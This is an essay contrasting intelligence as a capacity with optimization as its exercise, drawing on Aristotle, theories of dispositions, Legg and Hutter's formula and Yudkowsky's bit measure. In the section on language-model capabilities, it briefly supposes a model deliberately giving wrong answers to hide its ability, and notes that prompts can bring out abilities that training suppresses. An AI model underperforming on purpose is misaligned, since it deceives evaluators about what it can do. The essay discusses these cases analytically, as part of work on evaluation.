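# Intelligence as a capacity and optimization as its use

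## Having a capacity and using it

People call a chess engine, a program that chooses chess moves, strong even when it is switched off and winning no games. Its strength is a capacity: what a system could achieve across a range of situations, whether or not it ever acts. Exerted optimization is the effect a system actually has in moving outcomes towards a goal, such as the engine's effect on the result of a game it is playing. The two mostly go together, since a strong engine that plays will usually win, and ordinary talk doesn't need to separate them. Writers on artificial intelligence do need to, because their definitions disagree about a system that could do a great deal but does nothing. Some define intelligence as a capacity to reach goals in many settings, while others look at how far a system pushes the world towards outcomes that would otherwise be improbable.

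### The builder at rest

The dispute goes back at least to Aristotle, who reports in *Metaphysics* (book Theta, chapter 3) that some people, including the Megarians, held that a thing can act only while it is acting. On their view, a builder loses the ability to build when he stops building.

Aristotle answers that to be a builder is to be able to build. People acquire that ability by learning and lose it through forgetting, accident or the passing of time. On the Megarian view, a builder loses his art whenever he stops work and regains it when he resumes, with no lesson to explain how he got it back. By the same reasoning, everyone is blind "many times in the day", whenever they are not seeing. The view also rules out change, because someone who is sitting is not getting up, so he cannot get up and will sit for ever. Aristotle's own test is weaker than the Megarian one. He holds that a thing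 is capable of something if nothing impossible would follow from its doing it.

Historians are unsure how organised a group the Megarians were. *The Megaric Possibility Paradox* points out that the Greek verb in their thesis can mean either "can" or "be possible", which makes the thesis hard to translate precisely. The argument about the builder's art counts against the thesis as a claim about skills, and the argument about the sitter counts against it as a claim about what is possible.

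In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguishes two kinds of potential. A person may be a knower merely by being the kind of creature that can learn. Someone who has learned grammar is a knower in a fuller sense, because he can use his knowledge at will if nothing outside prevents him. Someone who is at this moment recognising a letter A is a knower in the fullest sense. Instruction takes a person from ignorance to knowledge by repeatedly changing what he is like, but he needs no further learning to use that knowledge. Earlier in the treatise (*De Anima* II.1), Aristotle likens sleep to having knowledge without exercising it. A computer on which someone could install a chess engine has only the first kind of potential, while an installed engine that is switched off has the second, like a grammarian who is asleep.

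### Dispositions and what can hide them

Philosophers today call such properties dispositions. A glass is fragile even while it sits untouched in a cupboard, and the puzzle is to say what its fragility consists in then. According to the simple conditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) finds in Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M were C to occur. On this analysis, the glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it.

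The analysis has well-known counterexamples. If the glass were wrapped in packing material, it would survive a blow, yet most people would still call it fragile. The packing masks the disposition by blocking the process by which a blow would break the glass, without changing the glass itself. Another kind of interference, called a fink, changes the object just when the test comes, as when a device cuts the current in a live wire the moment a conductor touches it. Interference can also produce a false positive. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish within earshot of a man who hates the sound of struck styrofoam so much that he tears apart any dish that makes it. This dish would end up in pieces if struck, even though it is not fragile.

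Chess engines can be in each of these positions. If a filter replaces every move a strong engine chooses with a random legal one, the engine will lose, but it will play as well as ever once the filter is gone. A weak engine will win if its operator secretly substitutes a better program's moves, but not because of its own strength.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen respond by keeping the simple conditional and correcting the description. They say the wrapped glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Lewis instead changed the analysis. On his version, an object has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property (a property of the object itself, such as its molecular structure) that would combine with the triggering circumstances to cause the response, if the object kept the property for long enough in those circumstances. This handles the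 wire, whose condition the device alters, but not the glass, which keeps its structure throughout and still does not break. For the glass, Lewis too fell back on specifying the circumstances more exactly. In the case of the filtered engine, the disagreement is about which object one is describing, since the program has kept its strength but the program together with its filter plays badly.

Two further difficulties also apply to intelligence. Someone who calls a glass "fragile" has not specified the triggering circumstances (does twisting count, or only striking?), and "intelligent" is vaguer still, so anyone defining it has to specify the range of situations over which to test the system. Dispositions also come in degrees, as David Manley and Ryan Wasserman stress in their criticism of conditional analyses. One glass can be more fragile than another, but a conditional is either true or false.

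### Ability in general and ability now

For people, the triggering circumstance is usually an attempt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) treats at length the corresponding analysis, on which a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. A good golfer who misses an easy putt is a counterexample, because she tried and failed but surely has the ability to sink putts like that one. On Romy Jaster's "success view", which accommodates this case, a person has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. Chess players already think of strength in much this way, since a strong engine loses some games and its reputation rests on the share it would win over many.

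Keith Lehrer's counterexample is harder to dismiss. A man has a pathological aversion to red sugar balls. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he is incapable of choosing to, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one. One reply separates psychological from non-psychological ability, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the ordinary notion includes both. Similarly, a program might contain everything needed for a task, but its training might have left it with no tendency ever to attempt it. The program has the capacity as defined above, because it could achieve the task if it applied itself. But its propensity, meaning what it tends to do as distinct from what it can do, is just as informative to someone who wants to predict its behaviour.

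Ability also depends on opportunity. A trained tennis player at the service line with a ball and a racquet has the specific ability to serve, because nothing prevents her from serving. Miles from any court and without a racquet, she keeps her general ability but lacks the specific one. The Megarians were therefore partly right, since in one sense a builder without bricks cannot build. But the distinction does not support their thesis, because the player at the line has the specific ability before she swings, and a builder resting beside his bricks can build in every sense. A chess engine on a disk in a drawer has only the general ability to play. It gains the specific ability once someone loads it on a running computer and sets up a position, even before it makes a move. In AI evaluation, a system's affordances are the tools, access and opportunities that its surroundings give it. The psychologist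 J. J. Gibson had earlier used the word for what things offer to those who act on them, such as the edibility of an apple.

A general ability in this sense need not be broad. A player who can serve only on a windless day and a well-kept court still has that general ability in a gale, but the ability is local. Simon Kittle calls an ability global when a person can exercise it across a wide range of circumstances, and he treats the difference between local and global as a matter of degree. Definitions of intelligence that mention "many settings" require a global ability.

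Two recent papers differ on whether a capacity belongs to the system alone. According to Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities*, a disposition can begin or end only if its bearer changes physically. An apple that can float in water still has that ability on the kitchen table. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and they attribute it to the agent in its context, because an agent's performance generally changes with its context. They compare it to the power to light a bulb, which a battery, a wire and a socket have together but none has alone. They conclude that intelligence is tied to particular tasks and that different agents' intelligences have no common measure. Chess engines support part of this argument. An engine with a fixed time for each move will usually play worse on a slower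 computer, even with the same code, so a statement of its strength is incomplete without the hardware and the time allowed. But this dependence on context is not enough to show that engines have no common measure, because tournament organisers can fix both conditions for every entrant and rank the engines on those terms.

### Exercise and vehicle

The philosopher Anthony Kenny warned against confusing a power with its exercise or with its vehicle, the physical thing that underlies it. Peter Morriss, in a book first published in 1987, applied the warning to social power. Whisky, for example, has the power to intoxicate. Somebody getting drunk is the exercise of that power, and the alcohol is its vehicle. The power differs from its exercise because a sealed bottle already has it, and from its vehicle because saying that a drink contains alcohol doesn't tell us what the drink can do to anyone.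 Identifying a power with its exercise is called the exercise fallacy, and identifying it with its vehicle is called the vehicle fallacy. In politics, someone commits the exercise fallacy by concluding that a parliament has no power to dismiss a government because it has never dismissed one, and the vehicle fallacy by counting a state's tanks and calling the total its power.

Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, defends a version of the second practice. He argues that reducing power to resources is not a fallacy if one measures the resources relationally. How much power a sum of money gives its owner depends on how much everyone else has, and an account of resources can capture this by including their distribution.

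Applied to intelligence, the exercise fallacy repeats the Megarian position. It implies that the strong engine is stupid whenever it is off, and that an observer can infer from a system's inactivity that there was nothing it could have done. The vehicle fallacy would identify intelligence with a brain, with the stored numbers that make up a trained neural network, or with the amount of computing used to train it. Barack and Jaegle give a reason to resist this. They argue that intelligence is not a mechanism, because people's brains differ, sometimes dramatically, without a matching difference in intelligence, and an artificial network may be intelligent although it is built quite unlike a brain. A version of Dowding's defence also applies to intelligence. The number of processors is a poor guide to who will win a chess match until one knows what the opponent has and how well each program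 uses its hardware, but with those facts it may predict the result rather well.

It is still reasonable to measure what systems actually do. Someone who records an engine's effect on the games it plays is measuring an exercise of its capacity, and is mistaken only if they present the result as the capacity itself. Philosophers disagree, though, about what counts as an exercise. On one prominent view, a person exercises an ability to do something only when she succeeds in doing it. Carter rejects this view in *Exercising Abilities*, arguing that one can exercise an ability to do one thing by doing something entirely different. The dispute matters for measurement because an engine can play superbly and still lose to a better one. It has not been idle, but a count of wins gives it the same score for those games as an engine that was never switched on.

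### Policy, environment, goal and baseline

Attempts to measure either quantity also use the terms policy, environment and goal. A policy is a rule that gives a system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every situation it may face. A chess engine's policy is equivalent to a table that gives a move, or the probabilities of different moves, for every position, including positions that will never arise in a game. The environment is everything outside the system that responds to its actions and determines what it faces next. For the chess engine, this is the opponent, the rules and the clock. A goal is a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. The system does not need to hold the goal itself, because an observer can choose one and judge the system by it.

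The baseline is what would happen without the system, or with a system acting at random in its place. Suppose a chess engine wins 95 games in 100 against a club player, and a random mover would win none. Measured against the random mover, the engine's effect is all 95 wins. If the opponent instead always resigns before the first move, the engine and the random mover each win all 100 games. The engine is as strong as before, but its effect against the same baseline is zero.

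Capacity concerns the whole table, including entries for positions that will never come up in a game, while exerted optimization concerns the difference the system made in the situations that arose. But the table itself depends on whether we describe the program or the machine. The program on the disk gets a high score because its policy is the strong one it would follow when running. The same measure gives a very low score to the machine as it stands, unplugged, because its policy is to do nothing in any position.

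The oldest part of the disagreement is over which of these scores should be called intelligence, and some writers answer that capacity and its use each need their own measure. A more practical question is how to score systems that don't fully use their capacity, such as the idle engine, a system that chooses actions only by their near-term results, or a pure predictor that doesn't choose its outputs for their effects on the world. The remaining question is which quantity bears on danger, since an unused engine harms no one but somebody may start using it later.

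## The view that intelligence is a capacity

Calling a student good at mathematics implies that she has solved some problems and could solve others she has never seen. Barack and Jaegle appeal to this feature of ordinary judgements when they define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks. They also give the example of a talented tennis player, who could play any number of matches that will never take place. People judge animals and machines in the same way. Someone who buys a chess engine because it is strong expects it to play well in positions that have not yet come up.

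On the view that intelligence is a capacity, a person or machine can be intelligent and still fail a test of intelligence. In the test Alan Turing proposed, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) points out that if being intelligent simply meant passing, it would be absurd to ask whether a machine that failed might still be intelligent. But the question makes sense, because a machine may fail through a faulty connection, just as a clever student may fail an exam because she has a fever. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) adds that standard intelligence tests measure something that stays stable in a person over time and predicts later academic performance, as one would expect if the tests detect something that people keep when they are not using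 it.

Barack and Jaegle hold that a system needs some minimum potential to have any intelligence. A rock cannot play tennis at all, they say, so it does not count as an extremely poor player. Above the minimum, intelligence ranges from dismal performance to the best possible. They therefore prefer the word "disposition" to "capacity", which can suggest a standard of success that a cook who makes only bad pancakes would not meet. But capacities can also come in degrees, as chess strength does, so the choice of word matters little.

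### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to people, dogs, flies, robots and programs. They collected experts' informal definitions and summed up what these had in common as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this phrase into a formula.

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent repeatedly sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a numerical reward. Rewards take the place of instructions because they did not want to assume that every machine understands language. Similarly, an experimenter cannot tell a rat its goal but can give it food for doing the right thing. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that using rewards this way makes results harder to interpret, since an agent may do badly because it cannot solve the task or because it has not worked out what the task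 is.

The intelligence of a policy π is then:

Intelligence(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

An environment μ is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any history of interaction, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected reward, the average total it would collect over many runs in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on a fixed reference computer. The environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with each extra bit, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

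The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, as Legg and Hutter explained in an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. Giving simple environments more weight also fits Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Legg and Hutter find the same principle in Raven's progressive matrices, a human intelligence test in which the correct continuation of a sequence of shapes follows the simplest pattern. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, doubts that Occam's razor belongs in the formula. He argues that short programs make better answers, but environments are questions, and longer programs pose harder questions that arguably deserve more weight. He concedes that the weights must eventually shrink towards zero if their total is finite.

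This weighting can give a specialist a higher score than a policy that succeeds in many more environments. A policy that earns the full reward in a single environment of 3 bits and nothing anywhere else scores 1/8, or 0.125. A second policy that earns nothing in that environment but the full reward in a hundred environments of 10 bits scores 100/1,024, or about 0.098. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects more generally that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but an agent's score depends almost completely on its performance in the others.

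In one respect, the formula measures a capacity. It covers every computable environment, although no system will ever meet more than a tiny fraction of them. A policy's expected reward in an environment counts the same whether or not the policy is ever run there.

In another respect, it does not, because V(π, μ) is the reward that the policy would earn, which may be much less than the system could earn if it pursued the reward. A chess engine that works out the best move in every position and then plays the worst has everything it needs to win, but its expected reward is close to zero in an environment that rewards winning. It would do well in an environment that rewards losing, whereas an agent that adjusted its play to the rewards would do well in both. The formula therefore combines how much an agent can do with how far it takes the reward as its goal. A highly capable system that ignores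 rewards or does nothing will get a low score.

### One number for many abilities

The weights also depend on the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter thought that one could pick any, because switching to another changes every complexity by no more than a fixed amount, although they warned that it could alter how agents compare. Hibbard proved that the choice can make universal intelligence depend almost entirely on any one environment, such as noughts and crosses against a simple opponent. A designer can build a reference computer on which the one-digit program "1" generates that environment and every other working program begins with a long string of zeros. Noughts and crosses then has a complexity of 1 and a weight of one half, and by making the string longer the designer can make the combined weight of all other environments as small as he likes. An agent's universal intelligence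 is then half its score at noughts and crosses, plus a negligible remainder.

One remedy, which *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) attributes to Legg and Hutter, is to choose the reference computer with the fewest internal states. The choice matters even for AIXI, an idealised agent Hutter designed earlier. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own reference computer, but Hibbard shows that another agent could beat it if the measure uses a different one.

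Giving all environments equal weight does not solve the problem. Hibbard considered finite environments that never return to the same state, and weighted all those with the same number of states equally. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. For each environment that gives a high reward for an action at some point, there is another that differs only in giving a low reward for it. The agent passes each point only once, so it cannot use what it has learned to work out which of the two it is in. One agent can have more capacity than another only if some regularities in the world are more likely, or matter more, than others.

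Everyday abilities rely on such regularities too. Barack and Jaegle describe a man with Alzheimer's disease who can still slowly find his way to a museum in Manhattan because the street grid limits how badly he can go wrong. A man with the same illness who is lost in the woods can only wander at random.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. They agree with Legg and Hutter that intelligence is a capacity, but they deny that anyone can reduce general intelligence to a single linear quantity without making arbitrary choices. Anyone who tried would have to divide all possible goals and environments into types and decide how much each type counts. One such model might assign a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be another, about as plausible,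 that gave a very different number.

An example from Barack and Jaegle shows that a small change in how tests are weighted can reverse a ranking. Agent A scores 1 on one test and 0 on another, while agent B scores 0.5 on both. With equal weights they tie. If the first test counts for 60 per cent, A leads by 0.6 to 0.5, but if it counts for 40 per cent, A trails by 0.4 to 0.5.

Ranking people on a single scale is less obviously hopeless, because some human abilities tend to go together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to have "strange intelligence", with superhuman ability in some areas, subhuman ability in others and surprising errors even where they excel. Their main example is image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Changes too small for people to see can make a classifier mislabel a picture, and critics have concluded that such programs understand nothing. But Andrew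 Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the data that people do not notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They conclude that neither one absurd mistake nor a high IQ score settles whether a system has general intelligence.

This is a strong objection to a single number, but not to the idea of capacity. If one system does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, it scores higher under any set of positive weights. In other cases, anyone comparing two systems has to specify which situations matter and to whom. Barack and Jaegle go further, arguing that even an infinite collection of environments with fixed weights defines just one task, maximising the score. This is true in a sense, but a task that requires an agent to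 learn thousands of different games is still much broader than chess, and people who call a system general usually mean that it has something like this breadth.

### The machine with stored answers

The losing chess engine raises a different difficulty, which Block had considered in connection with Turing's test. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He first improves on Turing's proposal by requiring a disposition to reply sensibly to whatever the other party types, rather than a pass on the test. This avoids misjudging a machine that passes or fails by luck, but it is still too strict. An intelligent machine would lack the disposition if its programmer made it believe that acting intelligently was against its interests, and a paralysed person may lack it too.

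Block's solution is to require only a capacity. He treats a disposition, roughly, as a set of conditionals of the form "if this question comes in, that reply goes out". For a capacity, he adds an internal state to the "if" part, so the reply goes out if the question comes in and the system is in the right state. In humans, that state includes suitable beliefs and desires and working organs, while a machine may only need intact fuses. On this account, the losing engine has the capacity to win, because it would win if its last step selected the best move instead of the worst. Barack and Jaegle keep the word "disposition" but get a similar result, since they say an intelligent agent performs tasks successfully when it is motivated to.

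Block admits that his account is sketchy about which internal states may appear in the conditionals. Without some limit, every blank computer would have the capacity to play chess, because it would play well if it were in the state of having a chess engine installed. Aristotle's contrast between someone who could learn grammar and a grammarian who is asleep suggests allowing changes of state that let a system use knowledge it already has, but not changes that supply the knowledge.

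Block then argues that even the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. People could type only finitely many conversations in an hour, because English has a finite number of words. Block imagines a very large team of programmers listing every such conversation in which one party's contributions make sense. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance.

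Block supports this verdict with a chess story. Jones plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once people know his method, they no longer take his play as evidence of intelligence. Block thinks that a programmed machine with general methods of learning and problem solving would have intelligence of its own, not just its programmers', and he does not think that intelligent beings must all work as humans do. He is sure that the stored-answer machine lacks the necessary "richness" of processing, but admits that he cannot say exactly what that richness is. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine is not intelligent but attributes this to the nature of its linguistic behaviour rather than to its internal processes.

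Legg and Hutter's formula takes no account of internal processes. As Hibbard notes, all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score comes from finitely many environments. Total reward in each environment is limited, so the agent collects nearly all of its expected reward there within some finite time. It follows that a large enough table of stored actions could score almost as well as any learning agent. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers it an advantage to define intelligence by performance that an outsider can measure, because people usually care more about whether an AI will perform well enough to replace workers than about how it does so. (The essay calls the ability to achieve goals "optimization power", a term that others use for the optimization a system actually exerts, and suggests reserving "intelligence"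 for that power divided by the resources used.)

If the table is complete, MIRI's approach leaves out nothing relevant to what the system could bring about. But a tester sees only a few of the replies. These are good evidence of how the system would answer other questions if a general method produced them, but if they came from a list, they show only that the programmers thought of those questions.

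### What a model would do if it tried

People who evaluate AI models want to know what a model can do, but they cannot test it in every situation. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt the old view that being able to do something means you would succeed if you tried. They apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which take in text and score each word or word fragment that might come next.

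Harding and Sharadin first identify the model with the mathematical function that produces the scores, and treat everything around that function as background conditions. These include the prompt (the text that puts a question to the model), the procedure for choosing a word from the scores, and any filters on the output. They regard this division as largely a convention, and think it reasonable to count surrounding software, or scaffolding, as part of the model to the extent that every evaluation keeps it the same. The division lets them say that a better prompt can improve a model's performance without changing its ability, just as poor light can make an expert on Ming vases miss a forgery without making him less of an expert.

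This suggests a simple definition, which Harding and Sharadin believe most practitioners assume: a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some background conditions. They reject it because success can be a coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer without adding the numbers. They also cite work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether a conclusion followed from given premises. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting conclusions that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

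On Harding and Sharadin's own analysis, a model can do X if and only if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds in doing X across questions when its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X. They call such output "trying", but they do not mean that the model makes an effort or has a will.

One proposed behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task is to change the input. The output should change if the difference matters to the task and stay the same if it doesn't. A model trying to add 23 and 34 should give a different answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to answer 57 fails the first part of the test. One instructed to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even if it happened to pick 57 the first time.

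To evaluate a model this way, testers ask it many questions under several sets of background conditions. They discard every output that does not count as an attempt, and credit the model with the ability if it reliably succeeds in the remaining attempts under at least one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing two models using the prompts that work best for each, because a shared prompt may suit one better than the other. They also acknowledge that in some tasks, such as translation, any change to the wording may be relevant and no amount of behavioural evidence can settle which explanation is best, so testers may have to examine the model's internal computation.

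The distinction between trying and succeeding helps explain what different techniques do. According to Harding and Sharadin, worked examples in a prompt help get a model to try the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes success more likely once it tries. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer, mainly makes models less likely to try harmful tasks. The underlying ability usually remains, so carefully designed prompts can still bring it out. Like the filter on the chess engine's moves, a perfect output filter would also leave the model's general ability intact.

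The definition mentions trying only in the "if" part of the conditional, so it doesn't require actual exertion. A model can have an ability it has never used, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody has struck it.

The effect of a model's effort is harder to remove from the evidence. If a model never tries a task, testers discard all its outputs and have nothing to judge. Harding and Sharadin advise caution even when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. It may also be hard to tell what a model is trying to do. Suppose a model works out each sum correctly and then adds one. Its answers change when the numbers change but not when the wording changes, so it passes the behavioural test for trying to add, and a tester might conclude that it cannot add. A better explanation is that it is trying to give the sum plus one, which predicts every answer. A model that deliberately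 gave wrong answers to difficult questions at irregular intervals would be much harder to distinguish from one doing its best.

The definition of a capacity may also have to include some tendency to use it. Harding and Sharadin imagine training so effective that no prompt could get a model to try to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but they think most people would say that the training had removed the ability. This is Lehrer's problem of the man who cannot choose a red sugar ball. If their account needs a repair, they would borrow one from Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues, who require that the agent have a practically available action that would typically lead to success if the agent tried it. Harding and Sharadin measure an action's availability to a language model by the probability that the model will perform it. With this repair, a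 model needs at least a slight propensity to do something before it counts as able to do it.

The losing chess engine has no setting that would make it try to win. If a programmer corrected its last step, the result would be a different engine on Harding and Sharadin's way of counting models. They accept that if a little further training gets a model to succeed at a task, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. A one-line correction to the engine would be the same kind of evidence, but the original engine would still lose. For readers who want to know how often a model will actually do something, Harding and Sharadin recommend measuring and reporting its propensity to try as well as its ability.

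## The view that what counts is the effect on outcomes

On the view that effects are what count, something is optimizing if it brings about results that would be improbable without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, gave the example of a friend driving you to the airport through an unfamiliar city. You can't tell which way he will turn at a junction, but you can be fairly sure where the drive will end. Yudkowsky used the example to describe regarding someone as intelligent, which means predicting the result without being able to predict the steps. If the friend turned at random, the car would probably end up nowhere near the airport, and on this view that comparison is enough to identify him as an optimizer.

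One can apply this test without knowing how the optimizer works inside. Someone who finds a dam across a stream can tell that something built it without knowing anything about beavers' brains. The test therefore applies equally to a person, a company and a chess engine. Block's machine with its stored conversations is a problem for definitions based on capacity, but not for this one. If the machine persuades a customer to buy a car, the sale counts as much as one made by a thinking salesman. The test also measures what a system actually does, which is what affects the people who have to live with it.

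### Counting bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky turned this idea into a number. An observer ranks the possible outcomes by how well they serve the optimizer's goal, then finds what share of them are at least as good as the one that came about. If the outcomes are not equally likely, she weights each by the probability it would have had without the optimizer. The last step is to take minus the logarithm to base 2:

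Optimization power = −log2(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Optimization power is about 10 bits if only one possible outcome in a thousand is as good as the one achieved, and about 20 bits if only one in a million is. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are as good. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because these shares quickly become tiny. One in a trillion is only about 40 bits, and shuffling the letters of a book at random would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

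The same formula works for chess. If a random mover would beat a certain weak player once in a thousand games, an engine's win over that player counts as about 10 bits. A win over someone who always resigns before the first move counts as zero.

The formula counts outcomes "at least as good" because almost any exact result is improbable. Any particular sequence of thirty coin tosses has a chance of about one in a billion, so an observer who decided afterwards that somebody had wanted that sequence could credit them with 30 bits. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that attributing a goal shorten the description of events. Stating the sequence as a goal takes as many bits as listing the tosses, so it doesn't shorten the description. If a coin always lands heads, attributing a goal to the coin doesn't shorten the description either. An observer who doesn't know a system's preferences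 has to use some of the evidence to infer them, and only the rest can confirm that the system is pursuing them.

A high score is not always evidence of an optimizer, though. One reply to Yudkowsky's post gives the example of a setting where any optimizer would exert at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The observer has to consider both how likely the result is by chance and how likely it would be if an optimizer were present.

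When a reader asked what distinguished intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals, Yudkowsky answered that he did not directly equate intelligence with bits of optimization in an arbitrary domain. His post defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", a phrase he explained in another post the next day. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, was very good at optimizing chessboards but could optimize nothing else. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. To measure efficiency, he suggested dividing a system's optimization power by the resources it uses, as MIRI's later essay also does.

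Requiring breadth makes capacity relevant again. Unless a system has already worked in many domains, its past results can't show that it is broad, and an observer has to ask what it would do in domains it has never entered.

### Objections from the replies

One reader imagined a puzzle with eight equally likely positions, one of them solved. A machine that solves it achieves 3 bits of optimization. If someone scrambles the puzzle and the machine solves it again, the total is 6 bits, though the machine is no better at puzzles than before. Bits from independent results add up, so the total is useful for recording how much work a machine has done but not for rating its ability.

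Dividing by the number of runs brings the rating back to 3 bits, but if another machine sometimes stopped short of the solution, a few unlucky runs would make it look worse than it is. The reader therefore proposed using the original number to measure the optimization exerted on a particular occasion, and defining the machine's power as the average number of bits expected per run. This average describes what the machine tends to achieve rather than what it did on particular runs, so it is a kind of capacity, though only for one puzzle.

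A different reply concerns an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, to power an endless search for signs that the coin survived. All this counts as only about 1 bit of optimization, because the coin already had an even chance of not landing heads. The goal limits the score, since no system can score more bits than it takes to single out the best outcomes in its ranking. Bits don't measure importance either. Yudkowsky himself describes a switch that determines whether the world is saved, and setting it correctly counts as one bit if it was equally likely to be in either position.

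A defender can reply that 1 bit is the right score for that goal, and that anyone who cares about the star should rank outcomes by what happens to the star. The same events would then get an enormous score. Yudkowsky's post also suggests rating a plan by how few of the possible plans have expected results at least as good. A plan that cuts the chance of heads to one in a million will then usually score higher than one that cuts it to one in a hundred. But a system's score on its own goal may still be a poor measure of how much it has disturbed the world.

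A person can also score more bits through knowledge rather than cleverness. If the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, as another reader supposed, he can bring about things that Einstein cannot, but nobody would call him more intelligent. The requirement of breadth doesn't handle this case very well, because money is useful in most domains. Economy works better, since the money he spends counts as a resource. An observer could also include the password in the baseline and compare him with someone who has the same account but spends at random. Only someone who wants to rate his intelligence needs these corrections. The high score correctly measures his effect once he starts spending. Similarly, an AI confined to a disk, another example from the replies, has no effect however clever it is.

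Bits also don't measure how hard a result is to find. One reader compared two tasks, each of which requires a string of ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be the same or different at will; they must all match, so only two strings qualify and success counts as 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must be a sound file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, but a programmer could do the first task in a few lines of code and might never manage the second. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the pattern at once. Someone who guessed blindly, and learned only whether each guess was right, would find it harder than the song. He thinks impressiveness is a more complicated notion, which should be defined in terms of optimization rather than the reverse. This is a reasonable defence,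 but the bit count still leaves out effort, which other readers wanted to measure by the trials or time a search needs.

### The world without the optimizer

All of these scores depend on the baseline, which can be awkward to construct. The woman in the car fully expects to reach the airport because she knows her friend is taking her there. To find the arrival improbable, she has to set aside what she knows about her friend but keep what she knows about the streets. So she must know which part of the world is the optimizer before she can use the measure to detect one.

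*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post by Matt MacDermott and a co-author, reviews several proposals. A critic argued in the comments that finding the right baseline is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, but the number of bits reflects this only if the baseline makes desert tacos improbable. Anyone who knew how improbable to make them would already understand most of what makes one task harder than another. The critic also imagined two buttons side by side, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but if the baseline counts all possible worlds equally, pressing the first scores vastly more bits. If the baseline is instead someone who presses one of the two buttons at random, pressing the first scores only 1 bit and pressing the second scores none.

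Another commenter objected that the score seems to fall as the observer learns more. A programmer who knows where her algorithm will finish is not surprised when it finishes there, but the algorithm is surely still optimizing. Alex Altair, who had proposed his own measure in 2012, replied that the relevant surprise is what one would feel if one believed that no optimizer was present. The programmer can calculate this without believing it. He added that Yudkowsky's number measures how much optimization is happening but does not define optimization, as length measures an object without defining what an object is. Altair defines optimization as the movement of a system's state up an ordering. His reply answers the objection about the programmer, but it doesn't specify what should replace the optimizer in the calculation.

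### Systems that recover from disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) avoids this question by looking at how a whole system changes over time. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

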